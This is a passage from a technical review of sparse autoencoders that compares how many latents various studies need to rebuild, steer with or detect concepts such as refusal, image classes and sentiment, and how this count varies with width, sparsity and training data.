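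Duplicate latents can raise the number needed to detect or suppress a concept without raising the number needed to reconstruct its direction. If an SAE has two latents pointing along "animal", either is enough to reconstruct the direction. But if each fires on different animal texts, detecting or suppressing the concept requires both.

### Which latents come back

Agreement between seeds fell with width in most settings, but the size of the drop depended on the network. On Pythia-160M, quadrupling the width at an L0 of 32 lowered agreement by 0.06, while quadrupling L0 at 4x width lowered it by 0.14. On CLIP, the same increase in width lowered agreement by 0.32. The effect of L0 also changed direction on CLIP, where raising L0 from 32 to 64 at 16x width increased agreement from 0.48 to 0.60.

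Training length may explain part of the difference between the networks. Choi and colleagues trained the vision SAEs on one pass through about 1.28 million images in batches of 128, which comes to around 10,000 updates, compared with about 122,000 for the language SAEs. Wide vision dictionaries may have needed more updates to converge, but the experiments don't test this.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* found that only 30% of latents were shared between seeds in an SAE with 131,000 latents on a larger model, Llama 3 8B. It also found that ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK ones at the same sparsity. Choi and colleagues' results on Pythia-160M agree, but on CLIP, at an L0 of 32, the TopK SAEs were more stable.

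A wider SAE can have more stable latents than a narrower one even if its average score is lower. A 16x ReLU SAE for CLIP with an L0 of about 128 had about 4,000 latents whose average cosine to their matches in the other two runs was above 0.7, while a 4x dictionary has only 3,072 latents in total. The wider dictionary also had many more latents that did not recur.

Some recurring latents hardly change with width. A CLIP latent for golden retrievers in the 4x ReLU SAE had a counterpart at 16x with a cosine of 0.99, and the TopK SAEs gave nearly the same result. Across the four networks, between 12% and 37% of recurring ReLU latents at 4x had two or more recurring counterparts at 16x with a cosine of at least 0.7, and the share was much lower for TopK. So most recurring latents did not turn into several similar ones. However, the 0.7 threshold would miss less similar counterparts, and L0 also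 rose from 32 to 128, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width.

Agreement between seeds is useful because nobody knows the true directions in a real network. On artificial data, Choi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between agreement and recovery of the known directions. But SAEs trained from different seeds can also agree on the wrong directions. One design, which selects its active latents one after another, had an agreement of 0.60 but a recovery score of only 0.25 in one setting.

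Duplicates can also inflate agreement, as Choi and colleagues found while building ConSDL, an alternative to standard SAEs. It replaces the encoder with a solver that finds the best sparse latent values for each input separately. On Pythia-160M at 16x, the solver alone left 9,767 of the 12,288 latents dead. Its L1 penalty shrank the latent values, and reaching the target L0 required a very strong penalty. They then used the solver only to select the active latents and recalculated their values without the penalty. No latents died, but 3,191 were duplicates.

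A penalty on similar latents that fire on the same input removed the duplicates. It does not affect similar latents that fire on different inputs, such as those produced by splitting. On CLIP, the penalty reduced duplicates from 5,564 to 1 but also lowered agreement from 0.85 to 0.78. The lower score is probably more accurate, because deleting near-copies from the version without the penalty, at a threshold of 0.6, also lowered its agreement to 0.78.

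The complete method had higher agreement than standard SAEs in most settings and almost no redundancy. Instability therefore results partly from how people train SAEs, and doesn't necessarily mean that the network lacks a stable set of features. However, Choi and colleagues tested the method only on small networks, and at 16x it took about ten times as long to train per token as a TopK SAE.

### Why studies choose different expansion factors

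The 1x expansion factor that Skierś and colleagues used would be an odd choice for a general-purpose language-model SAE. Their data described variations of a single concept, while an SAE for web text has to cover a wide range of topics. Their vectors were also longer than CLIP's, so their 1x dictionary still had 2,048 latents, two-thirds as many as the 3,072 in a 4x dictionary for CLIP.

Skierś and colleagues also chose the SAE's width by the share of latents in use, and did not compare the images that SAEs of different widths produced. At 1x, adding random combinations of the directions made images from a faster, less varied version of the model more like those from the original, and the directions did better than principal components for all five concepts. A wider SAE might have done better still, or might have added directions with no visible effect. Some directions had no visible effect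 even at 1x.

SAEs can also be judged by how well they match human-defined concepts. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, compare SAEs for vision models with concept bottleneck models, which use such concepts to make predictions. They ask whether small groups of SAE latents can reproduce the directions of those concepts. The best match came at a "sweet spot" of sparsity and dictionary size, so a wider dictionary was not always better.

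Rocchi and colleagues use labelled concepts because small changes in width, sparsity or the starting weights can produce very different dictionaries with similar reconstruction errors. But people label only some of what a vision model represents, and the best width for matching those labels presumably depends on how specific they are. The best dictionary for a set with one label for "dog" would be narrower than the best one for a set with a label for every breed.

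Which width looks best can depend on the measure, even within a single collection of SAEs. Among Choi and colleagues' TopK SAEs for CLIP with an L0 of 32, the 4x SAEs were the most consistent between seeds, but the 16x SAEs explained slightly more variance (94% instead of 93%). On the language models, the best single latent was a slightly better detector at 16x than at 4x, although L0 was also higher at 16x.

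None of these studies aimed to count the latents for one concept, so their preferred expansion factors don't carry over directly. A more reliable count would come from training autoencoders with several seeds at two or three widths, holding L0 fixed, discarding dead latents, and checking which of the concept's latents appear in every run.

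## Rebuilding a concept direction from decoder directions

To rebuild a concept direction v, an analyst looks for the smallest set S of latents whose weighted decoder directions come close enough to it. If dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i and xᵢ is its weight, the set must satisfy

$$\cos\Big(\sum_{i \in S} x_i d_i,\ v\Big) \ge \tau$$

The support size m is the number of latents in S, and τ is the tolerance. The cosine does not depend on length, which is acceptable because the analyst can rescale the result afterwards.

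A tolerance of 0.9 is less strict than it sounds. A vector with a cosine of 0.9 to v captures 81% of v's squared length. If the analyst scales that vector until its component along v equals v, the rest of it is an error about half as long as v. At a cosine of 0.7, the error is about as long as v.

The number of latents needed also depends on which v the analyst picks. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions for several kinds of refusal and non-compliance. The directions pointed different ways, but adding any of them increased the model's refusal rate by a similar amount. Rebuilding two such directions could take quite different numbers of latents, even though their effects on refusal are similar.

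### Searching for the smallest set

Checking every set of latents is infeasible because a dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 4 × 10^38 sets of ten. Finding the best set is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly, so researchers use approximate searches.

Lewis Smith describes the best-known family of methods, matching pursuit, in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Conmy, Nanda and colleagues, 2024), a collection of research notes from Google DeepMind. Matching pursuit builds the set of decoder directions greedily. It picks the direction with the largest absolute inner product with v and subtracts v's component along that direction. It repeats this on the remainder, called the residual, until the approximation is good enough. If the chosen direction has a cosine of ρ with the residual, the step removes a fraction ρ² of the residual's squared length,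 so the error can only fall. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) gives this as the main advantage of using matching pursuit instead of TopK as an SAE encoder.

Matching pursuit never revises a weight. Because decoder directions overlap, choosing a later direction can make an earlier weight wrong. Orthogonal matching pursuit refits all the weights by least squares after choosing each direction. Gradient pursuit replaces the refit with a single gradient step, which suits the chips that run neural networks. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), orthogonal matching pursuit worked better on real activations than two less greedy methods, apparently because activations are only roughly sparse.

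A greedy search can still miss the smallest set, so its count is an upper limit on m. Suppose v lies halfway between two decoder directions at right angles. Each has a cosine of 0.71 with v, and together they rebuild it exactly. If a third latent has a cosine of 0.75 with v and the rest of it is perpendicular to their plane, the search picks that latent first. Adding either of the others then raises the cosine to only 0.83, so the search needs three latents even though two are enough.

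A learned mask considers all the latents at once. Each latent has a weight xᵢ and a gate gᵢ between 0 and 1, and gradient descent lowers

$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i g_i x_i d_i,\ v\Big) + \lambda \cdot (\text{expected share of open gates})$$

Gradient descent can't train a gate that is only open or shut, so the usual method samples each gate from a distribution called HardConcrete, by drawing a random value between −0.1 and 1.1 and clipping it to the range from 0 to 1. Many gates are then exactly 0, but their probability of opening still changes smoothly during training. Raising λ gives a smaller set of latents. Unlike a greedy search, mask training can drop a latent it selected earlier, but it may still not find the smallest set.

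### Why the encoder picks the wrong latents

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) show in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* that the obvious shortcut, passing v through the SAE's encoder and counting the latents that fire, gives misleading answers. They computed a difference of means for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, from 340 pairs of prompts to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, then passed it through a Gemma Scope SAE.

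The strongest latent fired at 95 on the original input and at 89 on a vector of zeros. Four of the five strongest latents were the same for both inputs, so these activations came mostly from the encoder's bias terms.

Those offsets exist because ordinary activations share a large part that stays the same whatever the text. For the strongest latent, this constant part contributes a large negative amount, which an offset of about 86 roughly cancels. Since v is the difference between two average activations, it lacks the constant part, and the offset has nothing to cancel. Making v longer doesn't help, because it doesn't restore the constant part.

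A deeper problem is that the encoder cannot assign negative weights. Among the latents that fired on either set of prompts, 51.2% fired more strongly on the prompts without the behaviour. An accurate decomposition of v would give these latents negative weights, but the encoder sets them to zero. The encoder can also activate the wrong latent. In one case, v pointed away from the direction of a latent that fired on the prompts without the behaviour. A second latent, which rarely fired on either set, had a cosine of −0.82 with the first, so v pointed towards it and the encoder activated it.

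Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the individual activations instead, and subtracting the averages afterwards:

$$x_i = \mathbb{E}[z_i \mid \text{concept}] - \mathbb{E}[z_i \mid \text{no concept}]$$

Every input to the encoder is then an ordinary activation, and the weights can be negative. But the result includes the SAE's reconstruction errors on both sets of prompts, and it usually has small weights on a large number of latents, so the analyst still has to select a small set from them.

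Pursuit and masks avoid the offset problem because they use only the decoder. They can also allow negative weights, although some implementations forbid them to match the SAE's own latents. When two decoder directions are nearly opposite, a negative weight on one rebuilds v almost as well as a positive weight on the other. Choosing one over the other changes how the set is interpreted but has little effect on its size.

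### How splitting raises the count

Feature splitting can increase the number of latents needed to capture a concept direction from one to many. The following model illustrates how, but it does not describe any measured SAE.

Suppose the SAE has no latent for "animal", only latents for particular kinds of animal. Call "animal" the parent and the others its children. Each child's decoder direction has a cosine of c with the parent direction v. The remainders, such as whatever is specific to dogs or to cats, are at right angles to v and to one another. Equal weights are then the best choice. The sum of m children has a component of length mc along v and a remainder of squared length m(1 − c²), so its cosine with v is

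$$\frac{mc}{\sqrt{m^2c^2 + m(1-c^2)}}$$

The shared part grows in proportion to m but the remainder only in proportion to √m, so the cosine rises as children are added. It reaches τ when

$$m \ge \frac{\tau^2(1-c^2)}{c^2(1-\tau^2)}$$

| Cosine of each child with the parent | Latents for τ = 0.8 | Latents for τ = 0.9 | Latents for τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
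| 0.5 | 6 | 13 | 28 |
| 0.3 | 18 | 44 | 94 |

The number of latents needed depends as much on the tolerance τ as on the SAE. At c = 0.5, raising τ from 0.8 to 0.95 multiplies the number by almost five, so two studies with different tolerances could report very different counts for the same dictionary.

Realistic values of c are hard to estimate, but the model implies that two children have a cosine of c² with each other, so c can be checked roughly against measured cosines between latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) lists neighbouring latents from an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Pairs with related descriptions, such as anger, frustration and profanity, had cosines of 0.19 to 0.28. If each pair shared only a parent direction, c would be between 0.44 and 0.53, and rebuilding the parent to a cosine of 0.9 would take 11 to 19 latents.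 However, some pairs with much higher cosines had unrelated descriptions, so decoder cosines are an uncertain guide to shared concepts.

At c = 0.3, it is doubtful whether the latents are children. Leask and colleagues compare two SAEs for GPT-2 small and show examples of new latents in the wider SAE whose closest counterparts in the narrower one had cosines of about 0.3.

The assumption that the remainders are at right angles to one another matters more than the exact value of c. If the remainders resemble one another, adding children eventually stops helping. With c = 0.5 and a cosine of 0.1 between remainders, the cosine with v never rises above 0.88, however many children the analyst adds with equal weights. "Dog", "cat" and "horse" might all contain a component for domestic life, and summing them would strengthen that component along with "animal". Removing the domestic component requires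 another latent with a negative weight.

There can also be too few children to rebuild the parent accurately. Seven children at c = 0.5 reach a cosine similarity of only 0.84 with the parent. If the children's remainders cancel, the match improves, and the average of a complete set may equal the parent exactly. The seven day-of-the-week latents in GPT-2 small come close to this.

In this model, a wider SAE needs more latents to rebuild a parent if the parent's children are more specialised and so have a lower c. But sometimes a general latent remains with its decoder direction unchanged, as in the simplest form of absorption. One latent is then enough, however wide the dictionary becomes.

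### What chance alone would give

Any large dictionary contains a few directions that happen to lie near v. Among n random directions in d dimensions, the best match has a cosine of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}}$$

In the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B, the highest cosine similarity expected by chance between a concept direction and any decoder direction is 0.07 for 16,384 latents and 0.09 for 1,048,576. A single latent with a cosine of 0.5 is therefore far above what chance would produce at any width researchers have trained.

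Several chance matches can still add up. If every step of a greedy search found an equally good match, the search would reach a cosine of τ after about

$$m \approx \frac{d}{2\ln n}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\tau^2}$$

latents. For τ = 0.9, that is about 310 latents from the dictionary of 16,384 and 215 from the dictionary of a million.

These figures are too low, because a search uses its best matches first and later ones capture less. Counting the possible sets gives a firmer minimum. One can calculate the probability that m random directions capture 81% of a vector's squared length, multiply it by the number of sets of m latents, and find the smallest m at which at least one such set should exist. The table shows calculated rather than measured values for a random vector and a random dictionary.

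| Model | d | Width n | Best single cosine | Fewest latents for τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 131,072 | 0.18 | about 60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 16,384 | 0.07 | about 430 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 1,048,576 | 0.09 | about 250 |
| LLaVA-Next 7B | 4,096 | 32,768 | 0.07 | about 450 |

Making the dictionary 64 times wider lowers the minimum number of latents needed to rebuild an arbitrary vector in Gemma 2 9B by less than half. That minimum is still in the hundreds. The model's number of dimensions matters more than dictionary width. Rebuilding a concept with 60 latents could be no better than chance in GPT-2 small but would be good evidence in a model with 4,096 dimensions.

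This baseline is too easy to beat. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a trained dictionary's decoder directions, unlike a random dictionary's, concentrate in the high-variance ones. A difference of means comes from the same activations, so it should be easier to rebuild than a random vector even if it represents no concept. A fairer comparison would use a difference of means computed after shuffling the labels. Smith did test the reverse case by rebuilding real activations from a random dictionary, which performed very poorly.

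Smith also found that the sparsity used in training affects how well a small number of decoder directions can rebuild an activation. On a one-layer language model, he discarded the encoders of several SAEs and rebuilt activations from their dictionaries by gradient pursuit. The dictionary from an SAE with an L0 of 99 gave the best results, even when he allowed far fewer than 99 active latents. If the same holds for concept directions, a study that compares widths without matching L0 could easily mistake an effect of L0 for an effect of width.

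### Image classes in a vision-language model

Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) give the most direct count in *Line of Sight*. They trained ReLU SAEs on five layers of LLaVA-Next 7B, a model that answers questions about images, using image and text tokens. Each SAE had about 32,000 latents (an expansion factor of 8), with only about five active per token.

Their concepts were classes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. For each of 50 random pairs of classes, they computed a difference of means from the activations on image tokens. Adding this vector to the image tokens changed what the model described. When they steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, keeping the outdoor setting.

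Rajaram and colleagues then rebuilt these vectors with learned masks. Fewer than 100 latents approximated them well, while random vectors were much harder to approximate. The model's own neurons formed a worse dictionary than the SAE, although human raters found the neurons almost as easy to interpret as the SAE's latents.

Steering needed far fewer latents. Approximations with as few as 20 latents performed about as well as the original vectors when GPT-4o-mini rated the model's answers for coherence and for how closely they matched the target class. Its ratings agreed well with those of human raters. Steering evidently works even with a good deal of error in the direction, at least for changing the subject of a picture.

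By the arithmetic above, a combination of 100 latents could reach a cosine of only about 0.6 with a random vector in this space, so a close match with fewer than 100 would be much better than chance. But Rajaram and colleagues do not state what cosine counts as a good approximation, so the result doesn't give a value of m for τ = 0.9.

Each vector also contains two concepts, because it points from one class to another. The latents with positive weights fired on images of the target class, and those with negative weights fired on images of the original class. A direction for one class against a neutral background might need only about half as many latents.

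Rebuilding a class vector can take 20 latents even when L0 is 5, because the vector averages over many images and many patches within each image, and different patches can activate different latents.

Rajaram and colleagues also built vectors for the same classes from the model's representations of the class names, but these steered image descriptions no better than random vectors. A short list of decoder directions for the word "pizza" would therefore not have worked for pictures of pizza.

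### Training data and the refusal direction

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024) shows that the same direction can need one latent or dozens at the same width, depending on the training data. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues computed the refusal direction of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat as the difference in average activations between harmful and harmless instructions. They trained two SAEs on the model's middle layer, one using the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other using a million real conversations with chatbots. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents (an expansion factor of 32), the same settings and 400 million training tokens.

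To compare the SAEs, they ranked the latents by the difference in their average values between the two kinds of instruction. They then took the decoder directions of the top k latents and fitted new weights to reconstruct the refusal direction with the least squared error. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to reconstruct the direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE.

The chat latents were also easier to understand. Of the three with the largest differences, two fired at the end of harmful requests and had positive weights. The third fired at the end of harmless requests and had a negative weight. The corresponding latents in the Pile SAE included one that fired on new lines in text about chemistry.

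Kissane and colleagues attribute the result to frequency. Text about harmful things is common on the web, but harmful instructions are rare, so an SAE of this size gains little by using a latent for them. This agrees with the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet. More chat data makes harmful instructions more frequent, and a wider SAE has more latents, so either change should help. Kissane and colleagues tested only the addition of chat data.

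The training data mattered more than the model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat data rebuilt the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. Only one SAE was trained for each setting, so the variation between seeds is unknown. The latents were also selected by rank, which makes 32 a rough upper limit, since pursuit might have found a better small set in the Pile SAE.

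A refusal direction can also be sparse but require more than one latent. Kissane and colleagues mention work on Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, where matching the refusal direction's steering effect required a combination of latents. Gradient pursuit found two latents clearly related to refusal, and together they were enough. The same method worked less well for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. On Phi-3 Mini, three latents had a weaker effect than the original vector, and in two Gemma models no small combination reproduced the effect.

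### Steering with one latent or many

Rebuilding v closely may be unnecessary for steering, or even harmful, because v can contain parts unrelated to the concept. Conmy and Nanda found both outcomes in GPT-2 XL, using an SAE with 131,072 latents (an expansion factor of 82), most of which were dead.

The original steering vector for anger was the difference between the activations on "Anger" and "Calm". On the last token of "Anger", the strongest latent made up only 16% of the total activation, and the examples that activated it most were clearly about anger. Adding that latent's direction alone produced more angry words than adding the full steering vector did, at the same level of damage to the model's predictions.

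The wedding vector, the difference between "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly", was harder to rebuild. The concept was clearly split across latents, with two for "wedding(s)", another for the second half of "Weddings", and others for plurals and for spaces. When Conmy and Nanda kept only the latents that looked relevant, the result steered much worse than the original vector. Adding the three to five strongest latents from the negative sentence, with negative weights, improved steering a great deal, but they could not explain why.

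They also improved the original wedding vector by removing the directions of two latents that fired on spaces, which were there only to make the two sentences the same length. An exact reconstruction would have kept these irrelevant directions, so a larger m can result from faults in v as well as from splitting in the SAE.

A difference of means can also combine several real concepts. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, compared answers to medical research questions with answers to general instructions. They paired similar activations from the two sets, subtracted one from the other, and trained an SAE with 16 latents, about four active at a time, on the differences. After filtering, they kept two to four directions for each of the four combinations of model and layer they tested. In one case, the directions stood for cell signalling, medical treatment,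 research findings and disease.

Steering with these directions gave more consistent results than steering with the full difference of means. A language model named the main concept in each steered answer, and the average similarity between its descriptions was 0.33 to 0.46 for the separate directions and 0.14 to 0.21 for the difference of means. Hiramatsu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering accounts for part of the gain. Still, if an SAE needs four latents to rebuild a vector like this one, that decomposition may be correct.

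Liu and colleagues tested four ways of ranking latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B, and steered with the top 100 to 1,500. Steering success rose quickly as they added latents, then levelled off or fell. They also combined the top 50 latents with another 50 drawn at random from those ranked 51 to 150. Some of these mixed sets beat the top 100, so the top 100 were not the best set of that size.

Splitting may explain some of the ranking's mistakes. High-ranked latents generally had decoder directions close to a probe's direction, but so did a few low-ranked latents. Liu and colleagues interpret the low-ranked ones as fragments of the same concept that fire less strongly. Their method therefore adds each top latent's nearest neighbours to the set, weighted by similarity. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of this method and simpler ones on Gemma 2 2B.

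| Steering vector | Knowledge conflicts | Sentiment | Less toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 | 38.5 | 62.5 |
| Full difference of means | 60.3 | 42.5 | 70.8 |
| Probe direction | 42.4 | 44.8 | 63.5 |
| SAE latents ranked by difference in average value | 58.5 | 46.9 | 73.8 |
| The same, with neighbours | 59.7 | 47.5 | 73.8 |

The SAE latents beat the full difference of means on two of the three tasks, and on all three with Llama 2 7B. Adding neighbours brought only small gains, at most 4.5 points in any test on these two models. The probe direction barely worked on two tasks, which fits its role as a vector for detecting a concept rather than steering with it. Fluency was slightly lower with SAE latents than with the full difference, so stronger steering may account for part of their advantage.

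A single latent can also work much less reliably than the full difference of means. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) compared the two on Gemma 2 models. The full difference made the model answer in JSON, a structured data format, in 97.6% of cases, while three latents whose descriptions mentioned JSON did so in 43.9%, 25.6% and 0%. For answers in lower case, the gap was small. The full difference worked in 95.6% of cases and the best latent in 92.2%, even though its description had no obvious connection with lower case.

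On mathematical reasoning, one latent did better than the full difference. Xie made the push strong on the first few tokens and then reduced it, because a constant push often made the model repeat a word. The latent seems to have prompted the model to work step by step, much as an extra word at the end of the prompt might. One latent may therefore be enough to start a behaviour the model can already produce, whereas JSON requires the model to keep to a format throughout. However, Xie reports only one run of each experiment and did not test combinations of latents.

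Successful steering is also weak evidence of what any one latent represents. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) makes this point about interventions that combine a few decoder directions with positive and negative weights. Their success shows that the dictionary contains useful directions, but the latents being combined may never fire together.

### Comparisons across widths

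None of these studies decomposed the same direction with SAEs of several widths. The table shows why comparing their counts cannot fill the gap.

| Study | Model | Width and expansion factor | Latents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conmy and Nanda | GPT-2 XL | 131,072 (82x), mostly dead | 1 to steer towards anger |
| Kissane and colleagues | Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | 32,768 (32x) | 1 chat latent rebuilds refusal better than 32 Pile latents |
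| Rajaram and colleagues | LLaVA-Next 7B | about 32,000 (8x) | Under 100 to rebuild a difference between image classes, about 20 to steer |

The SAEs with the highest expansion factors gave the lowest counts, but the studies also differ in model, concept, training data, L0 and selection method. The Pile and chat SAEs gave very different counts despite having the same expansion factor, so the pattern could easily be unrelated to width.

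Chanin and colleagues came closest to a controlled test in their spelling experiments. They steered the same model with SAEs of two widths, but they used one latent per letter and did not examine how many would have been enough.

Kissane and colleagues propose repeating their refusal test on the existing Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, which go up to a million latents. The test would need a fixed tolerance, matched L0 and a baseline with shuffled labels. It would also have to account for the widest SAEs being trained less relative to their size, which could raise the number of latents needed for reasons unrelated to splitting.

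## Detecting a concept with few latents

Researchers use sparse probes to measure how many latents it takes to detect a concept. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) built such probes for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they ran Gemma 2 9B on labelled texts and passed the activation at each text's last token through a Gemma Scope SAE. They then ranked the latents by how much their average values differed between the two classes, kept the top m and fitted a logistic regression to their values. For comparison, they fitted ordinary probes to all 3,584 numbers in the raw activation.

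They scored every probe by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of true cases found against the share of false alarms as the threshold for a "yes" changes. AUC equals the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For a latent that is simply on or off, and fires on a share r of the texts with the concept and a share f of the others,

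$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(r - f)$$

Ranking latents by average gap is quick, but a latent can rank high by firing strongly on a few texts rather than reliably on most of them. Suppose one latent fires at 10 on a fifth of animal texts and another fires at 1 on nine-tenths of them, and neither fires on anything else. The first has the larger gap (2 against 0.9) but the lower AUC (0.60 against 0.95). The m at which a ranked probe reaches a given AUC is therefore an upper limit on the number of latents the task needs.

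### Why detection can take more latents than rebuilding, or fewer

Absorption leaves gaps in a latent's coverage, as in the first-letter experiments. If an "animal" latent fires only on animal texts and misses only those about dogs, which are a fifth of the animal texts, its AUC is 0.90. Detecting the dog texts as well takes a second latent, even if the first has exactly the right decoder direction.

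Splitting can raise the count much further. Suppose there are C equally common kinds of animal, each with its own latent, and no latent for animals in general. A probe that fires whenever any of m latents fires has an AUC of

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{m}{2C}$$

Reaching a detection score of 0.9 takes 16 latents if there are 20 kinds of animal and 80 if there are 100. Reconstructing the animal direction to a cosine of 0.9 would take 13 latents in either case, if each kind's direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the animal direction and the remaining components are at right angles to each other. Real detection tasks are usually easier, because a few kinds account for most of the texts and one text can mention several animals.

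Detecting a concept can also take far fewer latents than reconstructing its direction, because any latent that correlates with the concept in the test data can serve as a detector. In a dataset of local news, a latent for veterinary clinics might separate texts about animals from texts about tax law very well, even if its decoder direction has little relation to animals.

### The best single latent

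Gao and colleagues tested single latents on 61 tasks, including sentiment and language identification. On GPT-2 small, they scored the best latent for each task by its cross-entropy, a loss that is especially high for confident mistakes. The best latents generally scored better in wider SAEs. Scores improved as k increased, then worsened at higher values, and TopK SAEs mostly did better than ReLU ones. In SAEs for GPT-4, the best latents kept improving throughout training, although the training uses no labels.

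The test favours wide SAEs in some ways. Gao and colleagues used pre-activations, the encoder's outputs before TopK sets most of them to zero. A "dog" latent that never fires on text about cats may still have a higher pre-activation there than on text about tax law, so it can detect animals even after the animal concept has split into narrower latents. A larger dictionary also offers more candidates for the best latent, which would improve the score somewhat even if the latents were no better on average. The baseline was a single coordinate of the residual stream, a much weaker detector than a linear probe that combines all the coordinates.

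Kantamneni and colleagues examined what the best latents respond to. They tested a task's 128 top-ranked latents one at a time, using an SAE with 131,000 latents and an L0 of 114. The table lists some of those that performed best.

| Task | AUC of the best latent | What the latent responds to |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase "living room" | 0.999 | Living rooms and parlours |
| Fake news | 0.968 | Conspiracy theories and secret organisations |
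| Basketball players | 0.943 | Basketball teams, players and terms |
| Male historical figures | 0.892 | References to women |
| Text written by AI | 0.816 | Mostly full stops and other punctuation |
| Headlines from Obama's presidency | 0.782 | Strings of numbers |

The latent for women works because a probe can give it a negative weight. The conspiracy latent is a reasonable clue to fake news, although the two concepts are different. The punctuation latent works because of a fault in the dataset, where AI-written texts more often end in a full stop and human ones in a space. Another latent scored about 0.99 on three separate news-topic tasks, apparently because it tracks the length of the text. A high score from one latent is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has a latent for the concept, unless someone also checks what makes that latent fire.

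A latent that performs well on its task can still miss part of the concept. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences for "living room" into French, the latent's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.64. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The latent responded more weakly to every translation than to the English phrase, and not at all to the French one. Adding more of the top-ranked latents would probably not have helped much, since none of the next seven scored above 0.65 on the French sentences.

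### Probe results across widths

The 113-task study also covers the widest range of large SAEs, from 16,384 latents to about a million (expansion factors of 4.6 to 293). Averaged over tasks, L0 values and numbers of latents in the probe, performance was almost flat across widths, with narrower SAEs doing slightly better. A higher L0 or a larger m helped much more.

Kantamneni and colleagues also plotted each task's AUC against the number of latents used, m, from 1 to 512, for one SAE with 131,000 latents. AUC rose with m on almost every task. On most tasks it rose smoothly, which suggests that many latents each add a little information, though some of that information may come from correlated concepts. On a few tasks it jumped at a particular m, which would happen if the ranking had placed one important latent too low.

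These results don't show how the support size changes with width. Widening an SAE could make the best single latent worse at detecting a concept and a set of 100 latents better, and an average over m would hide both effects. The task-by-task plots could show them if they covered several widths.

Leask and colleagues isolated the effect of width better, though on a smaller model. Their SAEs for GPT-2 small ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents, while L0 stayed between 35 and 44. They fitted probes using one latent or 50 latents on eight datasets, including ones for the sentiment of Amazon reviews and the language of a text. With one latent, the effect of width was complex and varied by dataset. They report no general trend with 50 latents either.

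They also tested how well removing latents can erase one class. They trained a separate probe for each class on the model's activations, removed up to 50 latents chosen for one class, and compared the effects on that class's probe and on the others. Their score for how well this isolates a class tended to fall as the SAE widened, though not steadily, and on only two datasets. Splitting would produce this trend, because if a wider SAE spreads a concept over more latents, removing a fixed number of them removes less of the concept.

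| Study | Model | Widths | Latents in the probe | Values used | Effect of more width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 2,048 and up | 1 | Pre-activations | Generally better |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 768 to 98,304 | 1 | Sparse activations | Depends on the dataset |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 16,384 to about 1 million | Average over many sizes | Sparse activations | Almost none |

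These findings are compatible. Benchmark concepts such as sentiment or a text's language are common, and the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet suggests that common concepts get their own latents at modest widths. Widening an autoencoder from 2,048 to 16,384 latents might give many of these concepts their first latent, while widening it from 16,384 to a million would mostly add latents for rarer concepts and finer versions of the common ones.

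For any one concept, the best latent would then improve with width up to some point, beyond which it would stay level or get worse. That point would depend on the concept's frequency, which would explain why the GPT-2 results vary between datasets. Splitting would do less harm to probes with many latents, because they can include several fragments of the concept. It would also do less harm to probes on pre-activations, because inactive latents still carry information there. Testing this explanation would require measuring how well the best single latent detects concepts of known frequency at each width, with sparse activations and a fixed L0.

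### From one latent to several

In October 2026, Choi and colleagues ran the 113 tasks on two much smaller models, using one latent and then five. Their TopK SAEs had an expansion factor of 16 and an L0 of about 128. The average AUC on GPT-2 small was 0.75 with one latent and 0.80 with five. On Pythia-160M, it was 0.72 with one and 0.80 with five. The best single latent therefore achieves most of the performance of five, but seldom all of it.

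The number of latents needed to detect a concept can depend heavily on the SAE's design, even when width is the same and L0 is about the same. Choi and colleagues scored probes on six image-classification datasets by the area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing scores the share of positive examples. For CLIP, the best latent in a TopK SAE scored 0.46 and the best five scored 0.53. With a design called iSAE, the best latent scored 0.24 and the best five scored 0.50, slightly more than the single best TopK latent.

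These comparisons all use one expansion factor, so they don't measure the effect of width. Choi and colleagues' comparison of 4x and 16x SAEs doesn't isolate that effect either, because L0 rises with width.

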